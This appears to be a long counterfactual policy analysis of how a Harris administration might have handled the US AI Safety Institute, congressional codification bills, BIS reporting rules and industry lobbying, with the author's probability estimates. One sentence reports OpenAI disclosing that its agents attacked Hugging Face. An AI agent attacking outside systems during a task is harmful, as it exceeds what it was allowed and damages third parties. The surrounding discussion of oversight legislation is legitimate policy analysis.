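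Classified testing answers questions that the institute could not. A tester without a security clearance can check a model for information in the published literature, but cannot tell whether it has derived something the government keeps secret. NSM-25 therefore directed the Energy Department to build facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, and to find legal and technical ways to move companies' models into them quickly and securely. Negotiating those transfers would have been delicate, because the developer would have had to hand over its model and might not have been allowed to know exactly what the testers found.

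The arrangement would also have added delays. The Energy Department had up to 30 days after receiving a model to finish its initial evaluation, and other agencies had 30 days after finishing theirs to share the results with the institute. If the institute had only a few weeks to test a model before its release, classified findings would often have arrived too late to affect the release. The chemical and biological tests were even further off, since the memorandum required only a plan and a pilot project by July 2025.

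### The developers' consent

Funding could not have given the institute a right to test models. A developer could have refused, offered a few days of testing instead of a few weeks, or handed over an unfinished version. The institute could then have complained privately or told the public. Telling the public would have been the stronger threat, but it would have risked losing the developer's cooperation on the next test.

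Companies cooperated with the institute partly because they got free advice from specialists, some of whom knew things about weapons that companies could not legally learn, and partly because they could tell customers that the government had examined their models. These benefits would have grown as the institute became more skilled, and so would the chance of an unwelcome finding. The institute did not face this conflict in 2024 because it found nothing that would have cost a developer much money to fix.

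Making the tests compulsory would almost certainly have needed a statute, but the voluntary arrangement could still have delayed or changed a few releases. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that by October 2026 a developer would have publicly postponed or altered a release because of the institute's findings. Private changes would have been more common and much harder for outsiders to confirm.

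### The British institute as a comparison

UK AISI is the best available guide to what a larger budget might have achieved without regulatory power. Like CAISI, it tests models with their developers' consent and can't block a release. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. CAISI had about $15 million that year, so UK AISI's funding must have been below $90 million. Biden's 2024 budget request would have raised the American institute's funding to a little over half that amount.

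The money seems to have produced more findings. Transformer reported that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, all 2026 models, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The companies published the British findings and credited them to the institute. This shows that a government tester could repeatedly embarrass the leading developers without losing its access, which is encouraging for the continued course, though it does not prove that the companies fixed every flaw.

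CAISI's absence from those documents is weaker evidence. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, so CAISI may have found flaws and reported them privately. A Harris administration would have had little reason to block publication, since the institute had published both of its tests under Biden.

UK AISI also has influence inside its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. CAISI's work, by contrast, apparently had little effect on the US government's 2026 decision to restrict access to Anthropic's models, even though CAISI had tested them days before the restriction. A larger budget alone would not have changed that,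 because the testers also needed someone near the president to read their results and argue for acting on them.

### Why Britain may be too flattering a comparison

A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and Parliament very rarely rejects its spending plans. Once the prime minister and the Treasury agree to give an AI institute tens of millions of pounds, it gets the money. Biden asked Congress for about $50 million for the US institute, which was still operating on $10 million when he left office. Harris would also have needed Congress to approve the money, probably with fewer allies in the Senate.

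The British institute has also had steady support from the top of government. Rishi Sunak held the first AI safety summit, and UK AISI kept its resources and its access to Downing Street after Labour replaced his government in 2024. Harris had announced the American institute and would have had some personal stake in its success. But the institute sat two levels down in the Commerce Department, and the dangers it tested for would probably not have been her first concern.

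Congress was cautious about funding AI testing even in 2026, after the dispute over Anthropic's models had made it a prominent issue. Members of the House Science Committee wanted to authorize far more for CAISI, and one draft bill mentioned $100 million. Transformer reported that a House rule capped the amount at $20 million. Republicans set that cap for an office run by their own president's appointees, and they would hardly have given more to one run by Harris's. There is about a 5 percent chance that her institute would have matched the British budget by October 2026.

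The comparison is unfair to the Americans in two respects. The leading developers are American companies that want contracts, permits and export licenses from Washington, so a US institute could have counted on more cooperation per dollar. It could also have called on the NSA and the nuclear laboratories.

The institute would also have kept receiving much of the British institute's work for free. The two had agreed to share their research and had tested both models together, and a Harris presidency would not have ended that. Spending a larger American budget on more of the kinds of tests the British already ran would therefore have added less than the funding gap suggests. The money would have added most in biology, nuclear weapons and classified hacking, where American agencies had knowledge they could not easily share even with an ally.

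## What the record in Congress shows about codifying the institute

Without a statute, a hostile president could change or abolish the AI Safety Institute. In 2024 members of both parties tried to write it into law and failed, and in late November 2026 the sponsor of a similar bill was still hoping for a vote. If Harris had won, Congress would probably still not have passed a statute, although the odds would have been better for a few weeks after the election.

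### Two bills for one office

Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate bill on 18 April 2024. The printed text, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), lists nine sponsors, four of them Republicans. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, sponsored the House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. The table draws on the Senate text and on Future of Life Institute's *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)* (2024), a comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

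| | Senate bill (S. 4178) | House bill (H.R. 9497) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets up the office | NIST's director, within 90 days | A center at NIST, under a new name |
| Main tasks | Voluntary best practices, support for red-teaming, security tools, ways to detect AI-made content | Standards, assessments, work with companies, a better understanding of AI security in government |
| Testing facilities | A joint program with the Energy Department | None |
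| Specialist hires | 30, until 2035 | 15, until 2029 |
| Money | None | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| Information from companies | Confidential | No government could use it to regulate the company that gave it |
| Duties on developers | None | None |

The last row matters most for the continued course because developers could still have refused a test if either bill had become law. The Senate bill would have let the institute assess AI systems using public or voluntarily provided information, and one clause ruled out any new enforcement power.

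The Senate committee also narrowed the institute's job before approving the bill. It dropped provisions for the institute to help agencies track incidents in which AI systems caused harm and to evaluate how foundation models behave after someone retrains them. It also changed the description of the institute's work from practices for "safe" development to practices for "reliable and secure" development. These changes probably made the bill easier for Republicans to accept, but they removed incident tracking, the task closest to what Washington needed in 2026, when several companies had accidents to report.

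The most useful part of the Senate bill was the testing program. NIST and the Energy Department would have tested models at the national laboratories, in classified facilities if necessary, giving priority to autonomous hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Biden later ordered much the same in his national security memorandum. A statute would have protected the program from a new president, though only for the seven years before it lapsed.

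The House bill's ban on regulatory use was its most disputed provision. The Future of Life Institute argued that it could stop officials from acting even when a model directly endangered national security. One argument for the ban is that a company will show testers more if it knows they cannot pass the results to a regulator. But a Harris administration was planning rules for the same companies. If the testers had found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the ban could have kept BIS from using that result against the model's developer. BIS would then have had to obtain the same information again through the reporting rule.

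The limit of 30 in the original Senate text applied only to technical experts hired under special pay rules, and the director could hire as many ordinary employees as the work required. The House bill's limit of 15 was probably of the same kind. The institute's supporters worried that these limits were too tight, and the Future of Life Institute, which treated them as limits on total staff, said that similar bodies needed 50 to 75 people. Funding was a tighter constraint than hiring. The $10 million in the House bill was most likely an authorization, which permits spending but does not provide the money, and this would explain why NOTUS reported that neither bill had dedicated funding.

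In December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican about to leave the Senate, and a small bipartisan group including the Democrat Jack Reed proposed a new office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers before deployment. The proposal was much stricter than either codification bill or anything in the Commerce drafts. Its sponsors introduced it with only weeks of the Congress left, too late for committee work, so it shows what a few senators in both parties would support but is weak evidence of what the Senate would have passed.

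### How the deal fell apart

The codification bill faced little open opposition. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. Leaders use voice votes when they expect no serious dispute. The committee had postponed the session several times, Axios reported. When it met, Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who led its Republicans, proposed replacing the bill with a ten-year moratorium on EO 14110, Biden's AI Bill of Rights, and anything similar, but no other senator supported his amendment.

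Optimism about the legislation persisted after the election. Obernolte told NOTUS that he was "highly confident" that at least part of it would move, either in the annual defense bill or by another route, and Lieu saw "a reasonable shot". Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had cosponsored the Senate bill only the week before, after Trump had won. Several large AI companies had also written to Congress in support. Bill Foster, the Democrat who dismissed a bill without funding as noise, was pessimistic. He thought Republicans would never sign on to anything that spent money or could be portrayed as regulation.

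Four dates mark the end:

- 7 December 2024: negotiators publish the final defense bill without the codification of the institute.
- 11 December: the House passes the defense bill.
- 18 December: the Senate passes it by 85 votes to 14. On the same day, Cantwell formally reports the institute bill to the full Senate, which takes no vote on it.
- 3 January 2025: the Congress ends, and every unfinished bill dies with it.

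National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) describes the defense bill as the last one expected to carry AI legislation that year. Sponsors of small measures like to attach them to must-pass bills, which get floor time and a presidential signature almost automatically. But negotiators prefer to keep these bills free of disputes, so a few determined opponents can keep a small measure out even when most members like it. Axios reported that a few Republican holdouts in the Senate, including Cruz, kept out several AI bills this way. Cruz could block codification of the institute by making it too much trouble to include, without persuading his colleagues that the institute was a bad idea.

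Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, gave a broader explanation that December. He said he and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had agreed to finish AI legislation before the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. Schumer had an interest in blaming the other party, and "AI legislation" covered more than the institute. But he did not blame Johnson and said their talks were continuing, which makes his account more believable than a general complaint about Republicans would be.

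If Schumer is right that Republicans abandoned the talks because they expected to write their own policy under Trump, a Harris victory would have removed their reason for leaving. But if Cruz and a few allies were enough to block the bill, they could have blocked it whoever had won.

### Whether a Harris victory would have saved the deal

With Harris as president-elect, Republicans would have had no new administration of their own to wait for. The institute would have continued anyway, leaving only its terms to settle. A Republican who distrusted her could have seen a statute as a way to limit the institute. Both bills confined it to voluntary work, and the House version also barred governments from regulating companies on the basis of information they gave the institute. Johnson was already negotiating, four Republican senators had put their names to the Senate bill, and nobody had backed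 Cruz in committee. Young said there had "never been a person that has offered a substantive objection" to the policy.

But many Republicans would still have had a reason to wait. Cruz would have become chairman of the Commerce Committee when Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, so a senator who wanted a weaker institute could have expected better terms in a few weeks. Cruz regarded the bills as an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation, and that argument would have been stronger under a president who had announced the institute herself.

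Harris's victory would also have made a statute less urgent for Democrats. NOTUS linked the push for one to Trump's promise to repeal EO 14110. With the institute safe for at least four years, Schumer would have had limited time in December and other priorities, such as confirming judges before he lost his majority. Supporters could have warned that a later president might close the institute, but Congress could easily have put off acting on a risk that would not arise until 2029.

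The bill also included provisions, added by senators in committee, that would have required the president to forbid federal agencies to promote certain ideas, including that developers should design AI equitably. The Future of Life Institute thought this could stop the AI Safety Institute from studying bias in AI systems. That would have been particularly awkward for Harris, who had made biased facial recognition one of her main examples in London. She could have asked negotiators to drop the provisions, but any Republican who had voted for the bill because of them would have wanted something in return.

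The record doesn't show which of these effects would have been stronger. The evidence from November slightly favors a deal, because Rounds joined and Obernolte remained confident even after Trump's victory gave them a reason to wait. But Obernolte turned out to be wrong, even though he was in a good position to know.

### What the votes would have looked like from January 2025

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. In December 2024 the Democratic side had 51 seats, so it needed nine Republicans. Four were already sponsors, which left five to find before the new Congress began. In the most likely Senate under Harris, with 48 Democrats, it would have needed twelve Republicans, or eight besides the four sponsors.

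A bill that cost so little and put no duties on companies could have reached eight. Getting a vote at all would have been harder. As chairman, Cruz would have decided which bills the Commerce Committee considered, and the Republican majority leader would have decided which ones reached the floor. A majority leader rarely gives up a week of floor time to overrule one of his own chairmen and help the other party's president.

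The sponsors would have had another chance to use the defense bill at the end of 2025, when Cruz's position would have been stronger than the year before. Negotiators normally consult the leaders of the committee responsible for a measure before adding it to that bill, and Cruz chaired the committee responsible for the institute.

Harris could have bargained with Cruz, who might have accepted a statute that renamed the institute, limited it to standards and security, and barred it from helping any regulator. Young had already offered to call it "something else". Harris's officials would have had to decide whether legal permanence was worth these restrictions, and they would have gained little from permanence while she was in office.

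### The same bill with a friendly White House

Trump's presidency provides a partial test. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that codifying the institute was an "important part" of the administration's AI agenda, according to MeriTalk. He wanted the office to concentrate on standards. Republicans controlled both chambers, and the most active sponsor, Obernolte, was also a Republican. These conditions were largely favorable for a small bill about a technical office.

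But progress was slow. Young promised in December 2024 to reintroduce the Senate bill the following year, but he and Cantwell did not do so until 26 February 2026, with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat. MeriTalk reported that the new version still excluded China from standards coalitions and expanded the government's authority to hire AI experts. Cruz now chaired the committee responsible for the bill, and there is no sign that the committee has voted on it since.

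In the House, Obernolte first tried a much larger package. On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Title I would have codified the institute, by then called CAISI, and set rules for frontier developers. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. It would also have overridden state laws on how companies develop frontier models, although senators had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

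As a single bill, the package would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors therefore divided it into eleven bills, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte introduced the bill on the institute, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June. It was clearly based on the 2024 House bill. The draft of 16 June, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), keeps the old title, "Artificial Intelligence Advancement and Reliability", as a section heading, as well as the limit of 15 specially paid experts and the ban on using companies' information to regulate them.

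The 2026 text improved on its predecessor by letting the director make voluntary agreements with companies for classified as well as unclassified tests, publish the center's evaluations, and send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Sending recommendations directly to the council would have reduced the institute's distance from the president, one of its main weaknesses. But the center still needed a company's consent to publish what the company had told it, and it had no power to make or enforce rules.

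The bill also authorized $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all, but the whole section would lapse five years after enactment. If Trump had signed it in December 2026, the center's legal basis would have expired in December 2031, more than nine months before the last authorized fiscal year ended. A similar statute would have protected the office from the next president, but not necessarily from the president after that.

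On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill, one of ten AI and data center measures that day. Members argued about money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the bill's $20 million "insufficient." He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the amount to $100 million and one to remove the limit on expert hires. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, favored a higher figure but wanted to authorize the center without undermining the bill's progress. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger amount.

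After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Kratsios told the committee in July that CAISI could use more resources (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). By then the White House, the sponsor, the Republican chairman and the leading Democrat all supported the institute and more money for it. Two months later, the bill had not reached the House floor, and Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process".

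### What the stall implies for Harris

The simplest conclusion is that Harris would have had less success in codifying the institute. A Republican Congress that did not do it for a Republican White House was unlikely to do so for Harris, who had announced the institute. Most of the obstacles, including crowded calendars, overlapping committees, and sponsors who hoped for a larger bill, were ordinary and would have existed under her too.

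This evidence is limited for two reasons. First, the Trump administration's support was real but mild. Kratsios endorsed codification when members asked him about it, which puts less pressure on Congress than a president telling the speaker he wants a bill by a set date. Second, the administration was running CAISI without a statute, so it lost nothing by waiting. Harris would have felt little urgency for the same reason, but she had more of a personal stake in the institute and might have asked more forcefully.

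Obernolte and his allies also tied codification to a national standard that would override state laws. Democrats would get codification, and Republicans and technology companies would get the national standard. Combining the two made the package larger and slower to move through Congress. A Harris administration with fewer allies in Congress might have settled for a bill about the institute alone, although Republicans could have demanded the same exchange in return for their votes.

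A comparison with another bill suggests that the institute was not codified mainly because congressional leaders did not make it a priority. On 1 December 2026 the House gave final approval to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy projects. *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that 46 Democrats voted for it despite opposition from environmental groups, and quotes one group's complaint that it had passed the Senate without the usual hearings. Common Dreams opposed the bill, but that does not change the vote count. Congress could pass a contested bill in the last weeks of a session when its leaders wanted to, and it had not made the same effort for an institute that almost nobody opposed.

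Harris would have had trouble changing that. She could have put a small bill near the top of her agenda, but she would have had to give up something else for it, and the party controlling the Senate floor could have asked for more in return, knowing how much she wanted the bill.

### Bills with duties for developers

While the institute bill waited, members of Congress proposed far stricter measures than anything they had seriously considered in 2024. The main ones were:

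| Bill | Introduced | What developers would have to do | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | Publish risk plans, report incidents, undergo outside audits | Commerce secretary, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | The act itself bars the release of superintelligence |
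| American AI Security Act | 10 November 2026 | Give NSA access before release for 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Release generally depends on following NSA's recommendations |

The FRONTIER Act was the most likely to pass because it came out of the Obernolte and Trahan draft and had sponsors in both parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the bill's threshold as 10²⁶ training operations, the same as in BIS's reporting rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill's emergency power, which would cover models that a company was still developing or using only internally. Biden's officials had never asked for this power, but a Republican with a computer engineering background was now sponsoring it.

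The American AI Security Act resembled Romney's 2024 proposal. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote it on the principle that voluntary tests could not replace a government review. But MeriTalk reported that a company could release its model anyway if the government missed its own deadline. An understaffed NSA team could therefore have missed deadlines, allowing companies to release models before the compulsory review was finished.

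Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsored the superintelligence ban. Lieu, who had sponsored the modest institute bill in 2024, planned to push an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and it would allow the homeland security secretary to order a shutdown after certain disasters. Senator Mark Warner proposed a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models, and Cantwell wanted developers to promptly report serious incidents, including the loss of control over an autonomous agent.

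None of this had become law by the end of November. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, with new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November instead. A group of 107 Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a recess so that the House could vote on AI safeguards.

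These bills are evidence of how Congress reacts to accidents. The attack on Hugging Face quickly led to proposals and support from members who had shown little interest before, but it did not lead to a statute within four months. If similar accidents had happened under Harris, her allies would have written similar bills, but the Senate would probably have been Republican. Her allies might also have found fewer Republican partners, since the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have belonged to her commerce secretary.

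### The November 2026 election

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. AI appears to have played a part, since 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice.

The result has already changed the bargaining. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The rewrite would also require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte wants to move sooner. According to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026),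 an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, he still hoped in late November to pass the summer's AI bill, which includes $100 million a year for CAISI, before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. If he fails, every bill in the table will have to be reintroduced.

From January, Democrats will find it easier to get a vote, because they will choose the committee chairmen and control both floors. They will still need four Republicans to end debate in the Senate, even if all 56 Democratic senators agree. Trump can veto what they pass. Overriding him would take 67 senators and, with every House member voting, 290 representatives, so they would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. An institute bill could plausibly win that many votes, or Trump might simply sign it. A strict law on frontier models would be much harder to enact.

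This result does not carry over to the continued course. The president's party has lost House seats in almost every midterm election since the 1930s, and under Harris that would have been the Democrats. If they had won the House in 2024 with about 218 seats, losing one would have ended their majority. Harris's best chance of passing a statute would therefore have come early in her term, and by November 2026 she would probably have been about to face a more hostile Congress. On the actual course, supporters of binding rules have gained allies in Congress partly because they were in opposition when the accidents happened. A Democratic Congress could pass a stronger frontier law in 2027 or 2028 than Harris would have got in her whole term, though it would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

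### The chance of a statute, and what its absence would have cost

The following are the author's own estimates for the continued course. The lame-duck Congress of late 2024 would have had about a 20 percent chance of codifying the institute after a Harris victory. If it had failed, the next Congress would have had about a 10 percent chance of doing so by October 2026. Together these give:

0.20 + (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.28, or a little more than one in four.

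The first figure is more uncertain. Someone who believes Schumer's account could reasonably double it, raising the total to 46 percent, while someone who thinks Cruz was the real obstacle would cut it to 10 percent or less. The second figure is low because Congress did not pass such a bill in almost two years under Trump, and Harris would have faced a more suspicious Senate.

The chance that Congress passes a statute imposing real duties on frontier developers, such as mandatory testing or incident reporting, is about 3 percent for the same period. Even after the accidents of 2026, Congress had only a few months to act before October.

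Harris's officials would have lost little at first if Congress had not codified the institute. The most likely statute would have given it no new powers and little or no new money. Scientists considering leaving a company for a government job might have valued the added security, and staff could have planned longer projects. The main benefit would have come in January 2029 or later, if a president who disliked the institute had taken office. Even that benefit is smaller than it looked in 2024, because Trump revoked Biden's order and still kept the institute.

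## How AI companies and their lobbyists would have acted

On October 11, 2024, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security asking it to require reports on frontier AI once or twice a year instead of every quarter. Ten days later, it joined 65 other organizations in a letter asking Congress to make the AI Safety Institute permanent. Many technology companies took the same approach under Biden, helping the institute, which had no power to compel them, while trying to reduce binding requirements. They would have had little reason to behave differently under Harris.

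### The letter supporting the institute

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, led the second letter (ITI and ARI, 2024). Signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Center for AI Policy, which wanted much tougher laws. Support had grown since July, when a similar letter had more than 45 signers (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). Elon Musk's xAI was the most notable developer that did not sign the October letter.

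The signers wanted Congress to authorize and fund an institute that would test AI systems before release. They expected a statute to give NIST's role "much needed certainty" and to keep the United States from "letting other countries write the rules". A company that sells worldwide would rather follow technical standards that its own engineers helped NIST write than adapt to a foreign law. It could also cite the federal institute when arguing against stricter state rules. Opponents of California's SB 1047 had just made a similar argument.

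The letter is good evidence that the developers would have kept cooperating with the institute under Harris, but weaker evidence that they would have fought for it in Congress. Signing a letter takes little effort, and this one did not overcome opposition from a few Republican senators.

### What companies wanted from the reporting rule

The trade groups' main complaint about the reporting rule was how often companies would have to file. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked for annual or semi-annual reports, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) asked for annual reports only. Both groups thought BIS's estimate of 333 hours a year for each company was too low. The Chamber noted that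 one report would need staff from computing, model development, red-teaming, sales forecasting and legal departments.

They were probably right that BIS had underestimated the hours. The best reply is that the cost was minimal compared with that of developing a large model, as Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) argued. Even if BIS's estimate was too low by a factor of ten, each company would have needed 3,330 hours a year, the work of fewer than two full-time employees. SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) also raised concerns about start-ups, but a start-up able to pay for 10²⁶ operations would have had little trouble paying for the paperwork.

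A slower schedule would have hurt the government more than it helped the companies. The company in the earlier example plans a run in May, finishes training on 3 September and releases the model on 10 October. Under the draft, its test results are due by 28 November. Suppose instead that notices are due only on 15 January and 15 July, companies have 60 days to answer, and BIS still takes two weeks to send its questions. The answers to the July questions would be due on 27 September and might include some early results. The company would not have to report on the finished model until 30 March, when its answers to the January questions are due. That is 171 days after the release, compared with 49 under the draft.

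The trade groups had a better case on confidentiality. CCIA and the Chamber wanted BIS to exempt the reports explicitly from the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records. SIIA objected to sending sensitive material by email, because encrypting an attachment offers little protection if the password is in the same inbox. The Defense Production Act already restricted disclosure, but that would not protect the reports from hackers. The Center for AI Policy also suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. BIS could have adopted one without weakening the rule, and probably would have.

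Some requests would have limited what BIS could learn or do. SIIA asked it to focus less on a "pause" in development or deployment and more on whether a company had the right safeguards. It also wanted BIS to recognize in its questions that outside evaluators usually cannot decide whether a model is suitable for release. The second request was reasonable, since the AI Safety Institute itself declined to give such verdicts. But BIS would have needed to know whether a company had any plan to pause if its safeguards failed, and asking would not have obliged the company to do so.

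Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that a threshold based on computing power could miss capable models and burden open-source projects. He was right that it could miss capable models, and the Center for AI Policy proposed treating the threshold as provisional and changing it as the technology changed. The burden on open-source projects would have been small at first because almost no models of any kind had reached the threshold.

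### Who might have sued

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the whole rule, repeating the complaint that Biden was misusing an emergency law. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, replied that presidents of both parties had long used the law for purposes beyond defense production, such as keeping natural gas flowing to California in 2000 and 2001.

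Bullock also read the developers' comments and found no fundamental objection to mandatory reporting. Anthropic asked for semi-annual reports, more time to answer, clearer definitions and better security. OpenAI went further, asking BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. The limit on use could have made it harder for BIS to use a report as grounds for further regulation, much like the ban in the House bill to codify the institute.

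Bullock concluded that a lawsuit was unlikely, because it would probably have to come from a company that had to report. This supports the fairly high estimate given earlier of the rule's chances in court. Still, companies are polite in public filings to an agency that also controls their exports, and a developer that had lost an argument with BIS over a particular question might have become more willing to sue.

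BIS also heard from people who wanted a stronger rule. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, filed for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked BIS to make companies report unexpected dangerous abilities within a week and hand over raw data from red-team tests. He also proposed a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of AI chips. The one-week notice would have been the most useful of these, because BIS would have received some urgent findings between quarterly reports. The registry would have covered far more businesses and would almost certainly have needed a separate proposal.

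BIS had requests from both sides, so it would probably have kept quarterly notices, given companies somewhat longer to answer and built a secure website. The author estimates about a 65 percent chance that BIS would have kept quarterly notices if it finished the rule, and perhaps a 15 percent chance of the one-week notice.

### Cloud providers' objections

The cloud rule met much stronger resistance. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose mostly small and medium-sized members include web hosts, data centers and companies that register internet addresses, asked Commerce to withdraw it. BSA (2024), which represents larger software companies including Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, accepted that customer checks could be useful if Commerce aimed them at the most capable AI models. Microsoft also filed its own comment asking for targeted requirements (Friedman, 2024).

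The coalition argued that the rule defined cloud services loosely enough to include blog platforms and family photo storage. It also compared Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per customer check with a survey finding that banks spent $500 to $4,500 per review. Banks are a poor comparison because money-laundering laws require more of them, but one coalition member expected that setting up the checks would take a smaller provider at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. Commerce could have met much of this objection by exempting small accounts and adopting BSA's proposed wording, which excluded ready-made software and software platforms.

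**Privacy.** The coalition warned that honest users would give false details or leave, and that people under repressive governments would suffer most. Those people rely on virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide internet traffic, and Commerce had suggested that its rule covered some VPN services. Commerce's best reply was that customers' details would normally stay with the provider, but hackers could have stolen them there. BSA wanted to cut the two-year retention period to 90 days. Excluding VPNs and shortening the retention period would have done little harm to Commerce's aims on AI, since nobody trains a frontier model over a VPN.

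The coalition cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which had concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. The committee draws its members from industry, but its conclusion is plausible because a capable hacker can use a stolen identity. The conclusion applies less to AI training, because a company renting a huge cluster for a month is harder to disguise than a hacker renting one server.

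**Loss of foreign customers.** European and Asian cloud companies would not have had to make these checks, so customers could have moved to them. Feldgoise and Dohmen, who were independent researchers, shared this concern about the AI reports. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, they supported the customer checks but advised the government to delay the AI reports until allies had similar rules. Commerce could have replied that few foreign providers had a cluster large enough for a frontier model. That reply would have been reasonable in 2025 but less convincing as other countries built more data centers.

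**Legal authority.** The coalition doubted that emergency powers covered dealings between Americans. BSA and SIIA (2024) argued more specifically that Commerce's proposal to have providers routinely report customers' records conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which bars providers from giving the government those records without a subpoena, court order or warrant, with narrow exceptions. One exception is customer consent, so Commerce might have required that consent in the rental contract. BSA suggested a neater solution, in which foreign customers would report their own training runs and the cloud provider would only check that they had done so. If Commerce had ignored the conflict, the 90 percent chance given earlier for the rule's survival in court would be too high for the AI reports.

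BSA's solution would also have addressed the coalition's complaint that providers can't see what customers run on their machines. But the government would then have relied on foreign developers to describe themselves honestly, even though part of the aim was to find developers who might not.

BSA also wanted Commerce to handle the customer checks and the AI reports in separate rules. NetChoice (2024), a trade group for online businesses, warned that the AI reports could slow experimentation. Large providers, small providers and outside researchers all criticized the AI reporting requirement, so Harris's officials would have been tempted to finish the rule on customer checks and postpone the one on AI reports.

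### California's SB 1047 as a test of Democrats

SB 1047 is the closest test of how Democratic politicians responded when the industry fought a frontier AI bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to be able to shut down models under their direct control and to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held developers liable for harm.

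Google and Mozilla opposed the bill, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) also lists OpenAI and Meta as opponents. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) names eight organizations that called for a veto, including NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Anthropic, an exception among the big developers, sought amendments and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

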